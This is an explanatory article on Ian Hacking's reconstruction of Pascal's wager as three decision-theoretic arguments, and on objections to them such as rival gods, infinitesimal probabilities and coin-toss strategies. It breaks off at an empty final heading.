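# Ian Hacking's "The Logic of Pascal's Wager" and its three arguments

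## What Hacking claimed about Pascal's text

Pascal's wager is an argument for living religiously even though nobody can prove that God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician who helped found probability theory, sketched it in a note published after his death in the *Pensées* (1670), a collection of his unfinished writings on religion. The note treats religion as a gamble in which the stake is a worldly life, the prize is eternal happiness, and a sensible player bets on God. In *The Logic of Pascal's Wager*, an article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, Ian Hacking (1972) found three separate arguments in that note.

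Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, called the three arguments the arguments from dominance, from expectation and from dominating expectation. In the argument from dominance, betting on God never turns out worse than betting against God and may turn out better. The argument from expectation gives God's existence an even chance and weighs the payoffs by that probability. The argument from dominating expectation needs only some chance above zero, because the prize is infinite.

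Hacking held that all three arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists his 1972 article as the most emphatic of several works that grant the wager's validity. Hacking was not recommending the bet, though, and the encyclopedia reports that he called the even chance "a monstrous premiss". In 1975 he reworked and expanded the article as *The great decision (1658?)*, chapter 8 of his book *The Emergence of Probability*. According to Kawalec (2023), in *Przeciw racjonalnej rekonstrukcji zakładu Pascala* ("Against the rational reconstruction of Pascal's wager"), Hacking concluded in this later version that the premises have long since lost their power to persuade and that the wager is useless as a defence of Christianity.

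### Two sheets of paper

Pascal's note is headed *infini – rien*, "infinite – nothing". It is fragment 418 in Louis Lafuma's numbering of the *Pensées* and 233 in Léon Brunschvicg's. The numbers differ because Pascal never finished the book, so each editor has had to choose an order for the notes he left pinned together.

The order inside this note is also uncertain. The 1972 article, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, describes two pieces of paper with "handwriting going in all directions" on both sides, full of erasures, corrections, insertions and afterthoughts. The date is a guess too, hence the question mark in the title of Hacking's chapter. Kawalec quotes Georges Brunet, who published photographs of the manuscript in 1956 and called the sheets a labyrinth. Brunet complained that printed editions hide this, because editors cut some passages, move others and smooth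 the transitions until rough notes read like a finished text. An addition that looks like the next step of an argument in a printed edition may have been a second thought about an earlier step, or the start of a new argument.

The number of arguments in Pascal's text depends on how one interprets it. Hacking counted three. The Stanford entry identifies the same three, interleaved in the text, and a fourth in the closing lines, where Pascal promises that the religious gambler will be better off in this life too. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, also count four, and class three of them as dominance arguments.

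### What the bet asks for

Pascal wrote much of the note as a conversation with a sceptic, who objects that the right course is not to bet at all. In W. F. Trotter's translation (*Thoughts*, 1910), Pascal answers: "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." Life is finite, and a person who keeps putting off the choice lives without religion in the meantime.

Later the sceptic concedes the reasoning but objects that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to do what other converts did at the start, which was to act as if they believed, take holy water and have masses said. Hacking therefore understood wagering for God as taking up a religious way of life that is meant to lead to belief, and wagering against God as not taking it up. The contents page of his 1975 book describes the wager as one "for acting as if one believed in God". The commitment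 is for life, so someone who wagers only on the last Thursday of each month, to use the Stanford entry's example, has not made the bet.

Philip Quinn and Jeff Jordan, two philosophers of religion, instead take Pascal's conclusion to be that one should believe in God. This reading faces the objection that people cannot believe things on command. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* illustrates the objection with an offer of $1000 to anyone who sincerely believes that the sky is green. It also gives the reply that belief could be a goal that a person can work towards but not guarantee, like getting to school. Nobody gets to school merely by deciding to; they have to wake up, dress and walk there, and they may still not arrive.

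James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), doubts that Pascal thought attending mass would produce belief. Pascal was a Jansenist, a member of a severe Catholic movement that regarded faith as an undeserved gift from God. Franklin argues that, for a Jansenist, religious practice could at most remove obstacles to that gift. This affects the wager's logic as well as its theology, because if someone can go to mass for forty years and never come to believe, the prize for wagering depends on whether God rewards honest effort, which Pascal does not settle in his sketch.

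Reading the bet as a choice of a way of life makes "you must wager" easier to defend. Someone can suspend judgement instead of believing or disbelieving, but they must either start on a religious life or not. Golding (1996) reviewed Jordan's collection *Gambling on God*, which reprinted Hacking's article. He complained that none of its essays asked whether the choice between believing and disbelieving really is forced, although Pascal needs it to be.

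### Decision tables and validity

Hacking's tool was decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts that the chooser does not know. A decision table sets such a problem out as a grid. The rows are acts, the columns are possible states of the world, and each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Take somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

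| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The columns must form a partition, a list of states of which exactly one must be true, such as "rain" and "no rain." To choose, the agent can calculate each act's expected utility by multiplying each utility in its row by the probability of its column and adding the results. If the chance of rain is one half, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 3 + 4 = 7, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0 + 5 = 5.

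That calculation supports a short, valid argument. The utilities are as in the table; the chance of rain is one half; one should do whatever has the highest expected utility; therefore one should carry the umbrella. If the forecast instead puts the chance of rain at one in ten, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.8 and leaving it has 9, so the advice reverses. The original argument is still valid, but its premise about the chance of rain is now false, and a valid argument with a false premise gives no reason to accept its conclusion.

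The table can also mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose half of all rain comes with a gale that turns umbrellas inside out. "Rain" and "no rain" still form a partition, but the single 6 in the first cell now covers two very different outcomes. The best-known objection to Pascal has the same form. If "God" means the Christian God, "God exists" and "God does not exist" may exhaust the possibilities but still lump rival gods together in one column.

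If the arguments are valid, as Hacking holds, an unbeliever must find a premise to reject. According to Kawalec, Hacking's account explains the order of the three arguments as a response to this. When a sceptic rejects the most doubtful premise of one argument, Pascal can move to the next, which doesn't need it. Alan Hájek (2003) notes in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that nearly all earlier critics attacked the premises. He contends that the argument from the infinite prize is invalid even if all its premises are granted.

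### How new the reading was

Hacking began *The great decision (1658?)* by saying that logicians had dismissed the wager, and wrote, "They have been mistaken." He defended the form of its three arguments. Each has a structure that decision theorists properly classified only in the twentieth century. Although Pascal never stated the underlying principles, he seems to have known what he was doing.

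Hacking also gave the wager a place in the history of probability. In 1654 Pascal had announced to the Paris Academy a new discipline, a "geometry of chance", which brought mathematical rigour to gambling. The wager applied that reasoning to a question that involved no dice or cards. Because the *Pensées* were so popular, Hacking argued, readers became used to the idea that a game of chance can serve as a model for other decisions under uncertainty. Against this background, he described the wager in his 1975 book as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". Hájek and Jackson accept "first" but question "well-understood", because the infinite prize still causes so much trouble. Modern versions of Pascal's arguments should also be read back into his text with caution, since they depend on a person's degrees of confidence, which, as the Stanford entry points out, Pascal did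 not separate from objective chances.

Hacking's 1972 article followed two earlier analyses of the wager in analytic philosophy, by James Cargile in *Philosophy* (1966) and Richard Swinburne in *Religious Studies* (1969). Cargile showed that rival gods are easy to invent, since for every real number one can imagine a god who enjoys contemplating that number more than any other activity. Swinburne observed that salvation may appeal more to some people than to others, in which case no single set of payoffs fits everybody. The Stanford entry discusses both points as objections to Pascal's decision table.

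Hacking's own contribution was to divide the text into three arguments, and this division became standard. According to its notes, the Stanford entry follows the 1972 article in how it separates the arguments, but differs on points of detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same article for the statement that the wager comes in three versions, and uses those versions as its headings. Some of its details differ from Hacking's. In its opening table, the believer is happier than the atheist even if there is no God, by 250 units to 200, whereas in Hacking's version of that argument the two lives are about equal. Students could also read the article itself in anthologies, since Harcourt Brace reprinted it in 1998 and Edinburgh University Press in 2002. It is fair to call the article "founding" if that means later writers start from Hacking's division of the text.

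### Whether it is Pascal's argument

Kawalec, who teaches at the Catholic University of Lublin, agrees that Hacking's reading is canonical among analytic philosophers but thinks Hacking gets Pascal wrong. He calls the reading a rational reconstruction, a term the logical empiricists Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach used for a logically tidy substitute for someone's actual thinking. He says Hacking took one passage from the four handwritten pages, translated it into decision theory and checked the result for validity. He adds that Hacking cited Brunet's study of the manuscript and then did what Brunet had criticized the editors for doing.

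On Kawalec's reading, the cut removed the purpose of the betting argument. After hearing the bet, the sceptic does not dispute the odds but says that he cannot believe. Pascal uses the bet to draw out this admission because it shows the sceptic that his passions and self-love, rather than a lack of reasons, keep him from religion.

Kawalec also draws support from the argument's origins. He regards the mathematical part of the note as a close paraphrase of the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond, who published a book on the immortality of the soul in 1637. Franklin, who calls Sirmond the closest earlier parallel to Pascal, quotes him at length. Sirmond wrote that if the matter were "equally doubtful on either side", nobody of good sense would refuse to lose an hour's pleasure, or to endure a pinprick for a quarter of an hour, when the alternative was to risk an eternity. A Latin edition of the book adds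 the example of a dice player who stands to win a penny or lose an everlasting kingdom. In 1638 the English theologian William Chillingworth asked who would be so in love with a penny that he would not spend it on a little hope of a hundred thousand pounds, and applied the same reasoning to "infinite and eternal happiness". Arnobius, a Christian apologist writing around the year 300, had already advised people in doubt to prefer the belief that carries some hope, though he used nothing resembling a probability.

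These precedents detract less from Pascal's originality than they may seem to. Golding points out that Arnobius and other early candidates argued for religious conduct or for an afterlife, and that none of them used such reasoning to support belief in God's existence. Sirmond's subject was also the afterlife. The Stanford entry, which mentions both Sirmond and Chillingworth, places Pascal's originality in his explicit treatment of the choice as a decision problem, including a rule for how much to stake at given odds. That originality can support Hacking's claim about the history of decision theory. Sirmond is relevant to Kawalec's argument because Pascal despised his teaching and had attacked him in the *Provincial Letters* for suggesting that good works might save a person who lacked any inward love of God. If Pascal borrowed the argument from an opponent, he may well have put it to a use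 of his own, but he may also have simply thought it was a good argument.

Some of Kawalec's smaller points are weaker. He observes that Pascal's account of geometrical proof requires defined terms and axioms, and that the note has neither, but people often give valid arguments in conversation without either. He also says that Hacking brings damnation into a note that never mentions it, but the note compares God's "justice to the outcast" with God's mercy towards the elect, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Golding has a more serious complaint about accuracy. He objects that Hacking makes Pascal say the bet works at any probability above zero, whereas Pascal turns to the payoffs only because he thinks the evidence is evenly balanced. Pascal's text supports both Hacking and Golding up to a point. It says that reason can decide nothing, but it also describes one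 chance of winning against a finite number of chances of losing, which need not be an even bet.

The passage that best supports Kawalec also creates a difficulty for him. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* quotes Pascal telling the sceptic that his passions are to blame, "since reason impels you to believe and yet you cannot do so". This diagnosis assumes that reason does impel the sceptic to believe. If the betting argument were bad, the sceptic could reject it for good reasons, and Pascal would learn nothing about the sceptic's passions. So even if Pascal meant the wager only to expose what holds the sceptic back, the argument still has to be good, and Hacking asked whether it is good.

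Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, compare the wager on its own with the wager as part of Pascal's wider defence of Christianity. They find that the isolated wager, which is the version philosophers argue about, is fascinating but greatly damaged by the standard objections. Placed after the evidence for Christianity that Pascal meant to supply, the wager escapes all of those objections, but the infinite prize is no longer needed and the argument becomes, in their word, "boring".

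Kawalec concedes that this version is a legitimate object of study, and writes that his criticism does not affect analysis of the argument apart from the historical text. He would like to reserve the name "Pascal's wager" for the text and call the argument that Hacking extracted from it the "Pascalian wager" or, more accurately, Sirmond's wager. He still objects that Hacking ignored the distinction, and that philosophers have mistaken the extracted argument for Pascal's own thought ever since.

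## The first two arguments: dominance and equal chances

Pascal starts the betting argument without any odds. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," Pascal tells the sceptic, and he concludes at once that the sceptic should wager that God exists. Hacking read this as an argument from dominance. One act dominates when it does at least as well as every other act in each state of the world and better in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, sets the passage out like this:

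| | God exists | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Salvation | Status quo |
| Wager against God | Misery | Status quo |

If there is no God, the two lives are worth the same. If there is one, salvation is better than misery. So a person who wagers for God never ends up worse off and may end up better off, and can work this out without any idea of how likely it is that God exists. How much better salvation is doesn't matter yet, since any advantage would be enough.

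In Hacking's 1975 version, as Kawalec reports it, the two lives are "essentially" equal if there is no God (the right-hand column). Approximate equality isn't enough for dominance, because if the religious life is worth even slightly less, wagering for God does worse in that column and no longer dominates.

Commentators also disagree about the word "misery". In Pascal's note it appears in a list of things that human nature shuns, "error and misery", not in a description of what unbelievers will suffer. Hacking took it to mean damnation. Some interpreters give it a utility of minus infinity, while others keep it finite. Hájek and Jackson find the infinite reading hard to reconcile with Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect. The argument from dominance works on either reading, and would work even if God simply let unbelievers die,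 because salvation only has to be better than whatever they get.

### Whether dominance settles the choice

Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the acts affect the states. Locking a bicycle, for example, lowers the chance of theft. Someone who overlooked this could argue against locking it, because the effort is wasted if a thief is going to take the bicycle and also wasted if no thief is. Wagering for God presumably does not bring God into existence, but the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raise the possibility that God helps people to wager for him. A person's wagering would then be evidence that God exists.

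This doesn't undermine Pascal's table, because the table has a stronger property that McClennen named superdominance. One act superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best, and it does strictly better in at least one state. Leaving the bicycle unlocked doesn't superdominate locking it, since losing the bicycle is worse than locking it and keeping it. In Pascal's table, the worst result of wagering for God is the status quo, which is also the best result of wagering against. So however the choice shifts the odds, wagering for God never averages less than the status quo, and wagering against never averages more.

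A strict atheist gives God a probability of zero, perhaps because she thinks the idea of an all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself. Only the right-hand column then counts for her, where the two acts tie. She may wager for God, but nothing requires her to, so Pascal's conclusion does not follow. According to the Stanford entry, the argument is therefore invalid unless Pascal adds a premise about probability.

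Hájek (2012), in *Blaise and Bayes*, argued that none of the three arguments is valid as Hacking reconstructed them. He strengthened McClennen's version of the argument from dominance in two ways that he considered faithful to the text, but still found it invalid. One of the strengthened claims, which Finnigan quotes from Hájek's later work in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, is that winning everything is strictly better than each outcome of wagering against God. A better prize gives the strict atheist no reason to wager for God, because she has ruled out the case in which she would win it. Hájek (2018), in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, again found all three arguments invalid, and found that Hacking had misrepresented Pascal's reasoning in several places.

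On McClennen's reading, one can reply that this choice involves no probabilities at all, not even zero. The Stanford entry illustrates such a choice with a magician's coin, which may be fair, two-headed, two-tailed or biased to any degree. A correct bet wins $1, and anyone who bets on heads gets a further $1 whatever happens. Betting on heads then pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while betting on tails pays $0 or $1. One should therefore bet on heads, even with no opinion about the coin. Pascal's statement that "reason can decide nothing here" suggests that he likewise assigned no probability to God's existence, and if he adds this as a premise, the argument does appear to be valid.

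The Stanford entry objects that Pascal later assumes that the sceptic does give God a positive probability. That inconsistency would be serious in a single argument. It is less serious if Hacking is right that there are three, since each can start from its own premise, although Pascal then can't use all three on the same person at the same time. The reply also gives the strict atheist no reason to change her mind, because she does assign God a probability, and it is zero. But Pascal may not have been writing for her. According to Kawalec, Hacking took the argument to be addressed to someone convinced by neither the miracles and prophecies nor the atheists' arguments.

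### The libertine's objection

Pascal's sceptic raises a different problem: "I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." In Hacking's account, as Kawalec reports it, this is the objection of a libertine, a freethinker who enjoys worldly pleasures. A religious life means giving many of them up, and if there is no God, the libertine gives them up for nothing. With some illustrative numbers in the right-hand column, the table becomes:

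| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Salvation | 6 (a pious life) |
| Wager against God | Misery | 10 (a worldly life) |

Wagering for God is still better if God exists, but it is now worse if he does not, so neither act dominates. Pascal had partly admitted this already. He told the sceptic that reason and happiness were at stake and that error was something to avoid, yet a person who wrongly bets on God has made an error and so has lost something. Since each act is better in one case, the choice depends on how much weight each case deserves, and Pascal therefore needs probabilities.

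### Two lives, three lives and eternity

The argument from expectation supplies them. As with the umbrella, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. For an act A with utilities u₁ to uₙ in states with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Pascal applied the idea to a game in which the player stakes one life at even odds. A player who refuses keeps that one life for certain. A player who accepts loses it half the time and wins the prize the other half:

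| Prize | Expected value of playing | Value of refusing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lives | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | One may play |
| Three lives | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 | One must play |
| n lives | 0.5 × n | 1 | One must play if n is more than 2 |

Pascal says that for two lives one "might still wager", and that for three one would be imprudent not to. He then replaces the three lives with the real prize, "an eternity of life and happiness". If three lives are worth the risk, an eternal life certainly is. The calculation also favors the libertine's side, since it counts a pious life as worth nothing if there is no God, whereas the table above gave it 6 out of 10.

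This calculation assumes that two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one. Someone might instead value a second life at only 0.6 of the first and a third at 0.3. Three lives would then be worth 1.9, and an even chance of winning them would be worth 0.95. That is less than the one life staked, so this person should refuse the bet that Pascal calls compulsory. At even odds, the argument from expectation can still work for such a person as long as eternal happiness is worth more than twice an earthly life, so the prize doesn't have to be infinite.

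Pascal also gave a general rule for stakes, in a sentence that is easy to read past. He wrote that the uncertain gain is matched to the certain stake "according to the proportion of the chances of gain and loss". The notes to the Stanford entry show that this amounts to the modern formula. Suppose a game pays W with probability P and otherwise pays nothing, and let f be the fair price of playing. The player stakes f for certain and stands to gain W − f. Pascal's rule makes the ratio of stake to gain equal to the ratio of the chances:

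f / (W − f) = P / (1 − P)

Multiplying out gives f − fP = PW − fP, and so f = PW, which is the expected value of the game. For a prize of two lives at even odds, the fair stake is one life, which is what Pascal's player stakes. For three lives at the same odds, it is one and a half, so a player who stakes one life is staking less than the fair amount.

### The even chance

All this depends on giving God's existence a probability of one half, a premise Hacking called "monstrous". Pascal seems to support it by saying that reason can decide nothing, so the question is like a coin toss. This is an inference from ignorance, which gives the two possibilities equal weight because there is no reason to favour either.

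The Stanford entry tests the inference with a lottery ticket. Either the ticket wins or it doesn't, but it doesn't follow that it has an even chance of winning. The entry acknowledges that Pascal has an answer, because reason can decide something in the lottery when we know how many tickets there are. The inference has a worse problem when we really are ignorant. If at most one of three gods can exist, and reason can decide nothing about any of them, each gets a probability of one half. The three probabilities then add up to one and a half, which is impossible. Listing the three gods and "no god" as four equally likely possibilities avoids the contradiction, but then each god's probability is a quarter. The answer therefore depends on how one lists the possibilities, and someone who is ignorant has no basis for choosing one list over another.

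The philosopher Thomas Morris defended the even chance in a different way. He imagined an agent who has evidence both for and against God, finds that it balances, and assigns a probability of one half based on that evidence. Some of Pascal's writing fits this better than it fits total ignorance. In a nearby fragment of the *Pensées*, he describes "seeing too much to deny and too little to be sure".

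Morris's defence makes the premise reasonable for some people, but it also limits the argument to them. According to Kawalec, Hacking likewise said that the argument applies only to doubters who are willing to call the chances equal. The philosopher Michael Rota openly accepts this limit in his modern version. According to the Stanford entry's notes, Rota's argument is for people who put the probability that God exists at one half or higher, and it replaces numerical payoffs with comparisons. If God exists, those who wager for him do much better than those who don't, and if God does not exist, they do at most slightly worse.

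The exact figure of one half matters less than Hacking's adjective suggests. If the probability that God exists is p, staking one life is worth it when the prize is more than 1/p lives. A sceptic who puts God's chances at one in ten should therefore still play for eleven lives. But for any finite prize, a sceptic can justify refusing by assigning God's existence a low enough probability.

### Rival gods

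All three arguments use the same two columns, and the many-gods objection is that two are not enough. Denis Diderot raised it in 1746, writing that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." Adding a column for a god who saves only Muslims leaves Pascal with no way to choose between Christianity and Islam, but it does little for the unbeliever, because someone who follows neither religion still has no chance of salvation.

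Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, works out what kind of god the unbeliever needs. A generous god who saves everyone is not enough, because believers would be saved in that case too, as well as in the case where their own god exists. The unbeliever needs a god who saves people who do not wager and shuts out those who do. Duncan cites earlier work tracing the use of such a god against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and finds a similar thought in David Hume, who suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would look kindly only on philosophical sceptics. With this god added, and piety again costing nothing, the table becomes:

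| | Pascal's God exists (p) | A sceptic-favouring god exists (q) | No god exists (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Salvation | Misery | Status quo |
| Wager against God | Misery | Salvation | Status quo |

The argument from dominance fails immediately, since each act now gives the best outcome in one column. It is also the hardest argument to rescue, because it makes no use of probabilities, and so Pascal's defender cannot reply that the new god is far-fetched.

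In the argument from expectation, both acts have the same expected utility if, out of ignorance, we give the three columns equal probabilities. More generally, let p be the probability of Pascal's God, q that of the sceptic-favouring God, S the utility of salvation and M that of misery. The expected utility of the first row minus that of the second is (p − q)(S − M), so wagering for God is better only if Pascal's God is more probable than the sceptic-favouring one. The argument from dominating expectation also has a problem, because both rows now contain an infinite prize.

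Most replies therefore try to show that Pascal's God is the more probable. One appeals to tradition. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition", and Franklin argues that Pascal was addressing men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that these men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the New World, and could easily have imagined more. In his entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that it is hard to tell a refusal to consider "bizarre" religions from simple prejudice. A Pascalian who tells atheists not to ignore an improbable God when the stakes are so high also can't consistently ignore improbable gods himself, and can only say that they are less probable than his own.

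William Lycan and George Schlesinger give a more theoretical reason for saying so. When several scientific theories fit the data equally well, we prefer the simplest. They argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest god to suppose, because all the traditional attributes follow from perfection, while a rival god leaves open questions about what it is like and why. This argument works well against a god with arbitrary tastes, but less well against the sceptic-favouring god. A perfect being might value honest doubt above belief adopted for a reward, so someone can accept that God is perfect and still not know who gets saved.

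Duncan bases his own version of the objection on that gap. He rejects the ambitious claim that any chance above zero of a sceptic-favouring god defeats the wager, since the relative probabilities still matter. He argues more modestly that a responsible person should not rate a god who favours Christians as more probable than one who favours sceptics. He concedes that only the first has a scripture supporting it, but considers the New Testament weak evidence because its accounts conflict and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses. This argument is not enough by itself. Weak testimony for one god and none for the other still makes the first slightly more probable, and with a large enough prize a slight difference decides the bet. Duncan also treats moral considerations as relevant, and his case needs them to offset that difference.

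Jordan's fallback position is that even if the wager can't pick out one religion, it "at least gets us to theism". The sceptic-favouring god counts against this too, and so does an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that involves no god. In a certain kind of atheistic Buddhism, people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, and filling the mind with thoughts about God prevents this.

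### Gains in this life

At the end of the note Pascal takes back what he had conceded to the libertine. Someone who wagers for God, he says, will be faithful, honest, humble, grateful and generous, and will miss only the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury. "You will thereby gain in this life," he promises. The Stanford entry ranks the outcomes accordingly:

| | God exists | There is no God |
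|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Salvation (best) | A better earthly life (second best) |
| Wager against God | Misery (worst) | An ordinary earthly life (third best) |

Hájek counts this as a further dominance argument and calls the relation "superduperdominance", meaning that the worst outcome of wagering for God is strictly better than the best outcome of wagering against. Unlike the opening argument, it works even on a strict atheist, who does better by wagering for God even if God does not exist. Hájek accepts that this argument is valid, although the choice it describes is no longer a gamble.

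Finnigan finds similar reasoning in the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, a Buddhist text based on teachings from around 400 BCE. The Buddha advises householders who cannot tell whether there is rebirth to accept that there is. If they are right, they can expect a happy rebirth, and either way, wise people will praise them in this life for their good conduct. The text assumes that people who accept rebirth will behave well and people who deny it will behave badly. Finnigan thinks this is probably the earliest recorded use of dominance reasoning.

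Pascal needs a similar assumption, and an unbeliever is most likely to disagree with him here. Some people are honest, generous and good friends without any religion. If someone like that wagered on God, she would be giving up her Sunday mornings and some harmless pleasures for virtues she already has. Pascal could answer that religion would make her better still, or happier, but that is an empirical claim that the decision table does not support. The table also still has only two columns, which leave out a god who favours sceptics. If she thinks such a god is possible, the best outcome of not wagering is salvation, and a better earthly life would not be better than that.

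## The third argument: an infinite prize at any positive probability

A sceptic can reject a wager for any finite prize by giving God's existence a low enough probability. Pascal prevents this by making the prize infinite. The gambler stands to gain "an infinity of an infinitely happy life" and stakes only something finite. This argument from dominating expectation is what most philosophers mean by "Pascal's wager".

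### Dominating expectation

The argument from expectation needs one definite probability, but the third argument only requires Pascal and the sceptic to agree on which probability assignments are admissible, meaning those a reasonable person could hold. In Hacking's definition, which Kawalec reports from the 1975 version, an act has dominating expectation if its expected utility is at least as high as every other act's under all admissible assignments, and higher under at least one. One should then choose that act.

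In the umbrella example, if p is the chance of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 − 2p and leaving it at home has 10 − 10p, so carrying it is better whenever p is above one quarter. Suppose one forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 60%. Two friends who agree that the chance lies in that range can agree to take the umbrella without settling which forecast is right. Dominance would not settle the choice, because leaving the umbrella at home is better if it stays dry. But if a 10% chance is also admissible, neither act has dominating expectation.

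When only one probability assignment is admissible, the argument from dominating expectation reduces to the argument from expectation. It also covers the argument from dominance if the acts don't affect the states and some admissible assignment gives a positive probability to a state in which the dominant act does better. According to Kawalec, Hacking considered it the most widely applicable of the three and held that it supports whatever act the argument from expectation supports. The latter claim is true only if the probability used in the argument from expectation is the only admissible one. If the chance of rain is 50%, expectation supports taking the umbrella, but dominating expectation does not if 10% is also admissible.

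For Pascal, every probability above zero is admissible. With f₁, f₂ and f₃ standing for any finite numbers, the table is:

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by a positive number. The expected utilities are therefore:

EU(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

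EU(wager against God) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

Wagering for God has the higher expectation under every admissible probability assignment, which is more than the definition requires. The libertine's complaint no longer matters either, because the expectation of wagering for God is still infinite even if a pious life in a godless world is worse than a worldly one by any finite amount.

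### What infinity adds

Suppose that, compared with not wagering, wagering for God costs 1 unit of happiness if God does not exist and gains S units if he does. Wagering pays if p × S is greater than (1 − p) × 1, so S must exceed (1 − p)/p:

| Probability that God exists | Wagering pays if S is more than |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 99 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 999,999 |

No finite S is large enough for every positive probability. A prize of a million is enough for someone who puts God's chances at one in a million, but not for someone who puts them at one in two million. If the range of probabilities has a lowest value above zero, though, some finite S is large enough for the whole range.

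Hájek and Jackson use this fact to replace the infinite prize with a finite one. Pascal was addressing human beings, and there will only ever be finitely many of them. Among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone must give the lowest, and a prize large enough for that person is large enough for everyone else. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, allows for a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than anyone could write down. But nobody knows how sceptical the most sceptical person is, so nobody can say how large a finite prize has to be, whereas an infinite prize is large enough for any positive probability.

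### Zero and infinitesimal chances

If p is zero, wagering for God is worth f₁ and wagering against is worth f₃, since ∞ × 0 = 0 by the usual convention. Pascal's premises don't make f₁ larger than f₃, and the libertine thinks it is smaller, so Pascal has to treat zero as inadmissible.

Hájek and Jackson give a reason for doing so. They compare God's existence with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone without a proof should not be certain which. They also point out that a probability of zero doesn't always mean that something is impossible. In standard probability theory, the chance that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, although it could decay then. Someone could therefore think that God possibly exists, assign this a probability of zero, and be unmoved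 by Pascal's calculation.

The argument can fail even if the probability that God exists is above zero. Oppy, in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, points out that such a probability can still be infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive real number. If the prize is ∞ and its probability is 1/∞, their product is about 1. Wagering for God is then worth about 1 + f₁, which may be less than f₃. Oppy argues that a thorough sceptic should assign God's existence at most an infinitesimal probability. For every whole number n, one can imagine a god who rewards only people who live for exactly n years. If such questions can't be settled by reason, there are no rational grounds for favouring Pascal's God over any of these, and dividing the probability equally among infinitely many gods leaves each with an infinitesimal share.

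Pascal seems to have anticipated the problem. He says that one must stake everything wherever the prize is infinite and "there is not an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain". Hájek takes this to exclude infinitesimal probabilities, and credits Pascal with having had the idea long before mathematicians made it rigorous. But Pascal also says that one would be right to bet with a single chance in an infinity. Excluding infinitesimals saves the calculation, but Pascal then has to show that both zero and infinitesimal probabilities are unreasonable. Few unbelievers can appeal to infinitesimals, though, because someone who puts God's chances at one in a trillion has still assigned an ordinary positive number. To follow Oppy, they would have to find a god who rewards only people who die at 37 just as credible as the God of Christianity.

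### Deciding by the toss of a coin

The philosopher Antony Duff (1986) and Hájek (2003) raised a different problem, which remains even if one grants Pascal all his premises. Instead of wagering outright, a person could toss a fair coin, and wager for God on heads and against God on tails. Letting a chance device choose the act in this way is a mixed strategy. Its expected utility is:

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

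So the coin toss is as good as wagering for God outright. Hájek and Jackson make the same point with a lottery of a million tickets, where the person wagers for God only if ticket number 1 wins. The expected value is still infinite, because one millionth of ∞ is ∞.

Duff went further and argued that no course of action makes it certain that he will not come to believe in God. If so, everything a person might do has infinite expected utility. Hájek's examples include going for a beer and even practising devil worship, since a devil worshipper may yet convert. All acts are then equally good by this measure, and Duff concluded that he had no reason to make his own conversion more likely. Rejecting Pascal's premises may not avoid infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who gives even a tiny probability to Pascal's having described the choice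 correctly must multiply that probability by infinity too, and calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

Hacking's definition requires the chosen act to do better than the others under at least one admissible assignment. If tossing a coin to decide whether to wager counts as an act, wagering outright never does better than it, so wagering does not have dominating expectation. One could defend Hacking by saying that Pascal's table has only two rows and the argument is valid for those two. The objection would then be that a premise is false, because the table leaves out the coin toss. Hájek replies that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and take the mixtures for granted, since there are too many to list. He adds that it may not matter much whether we call the argument invalid or say it has a false premise, because it is unsound either way. Hacking's general principle, that one should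 choose an act with dominating expectation, survives the objection, but Pascal can't apply it to wagering for God without a way to break the tie with the coin toss.

### Breaking the tie

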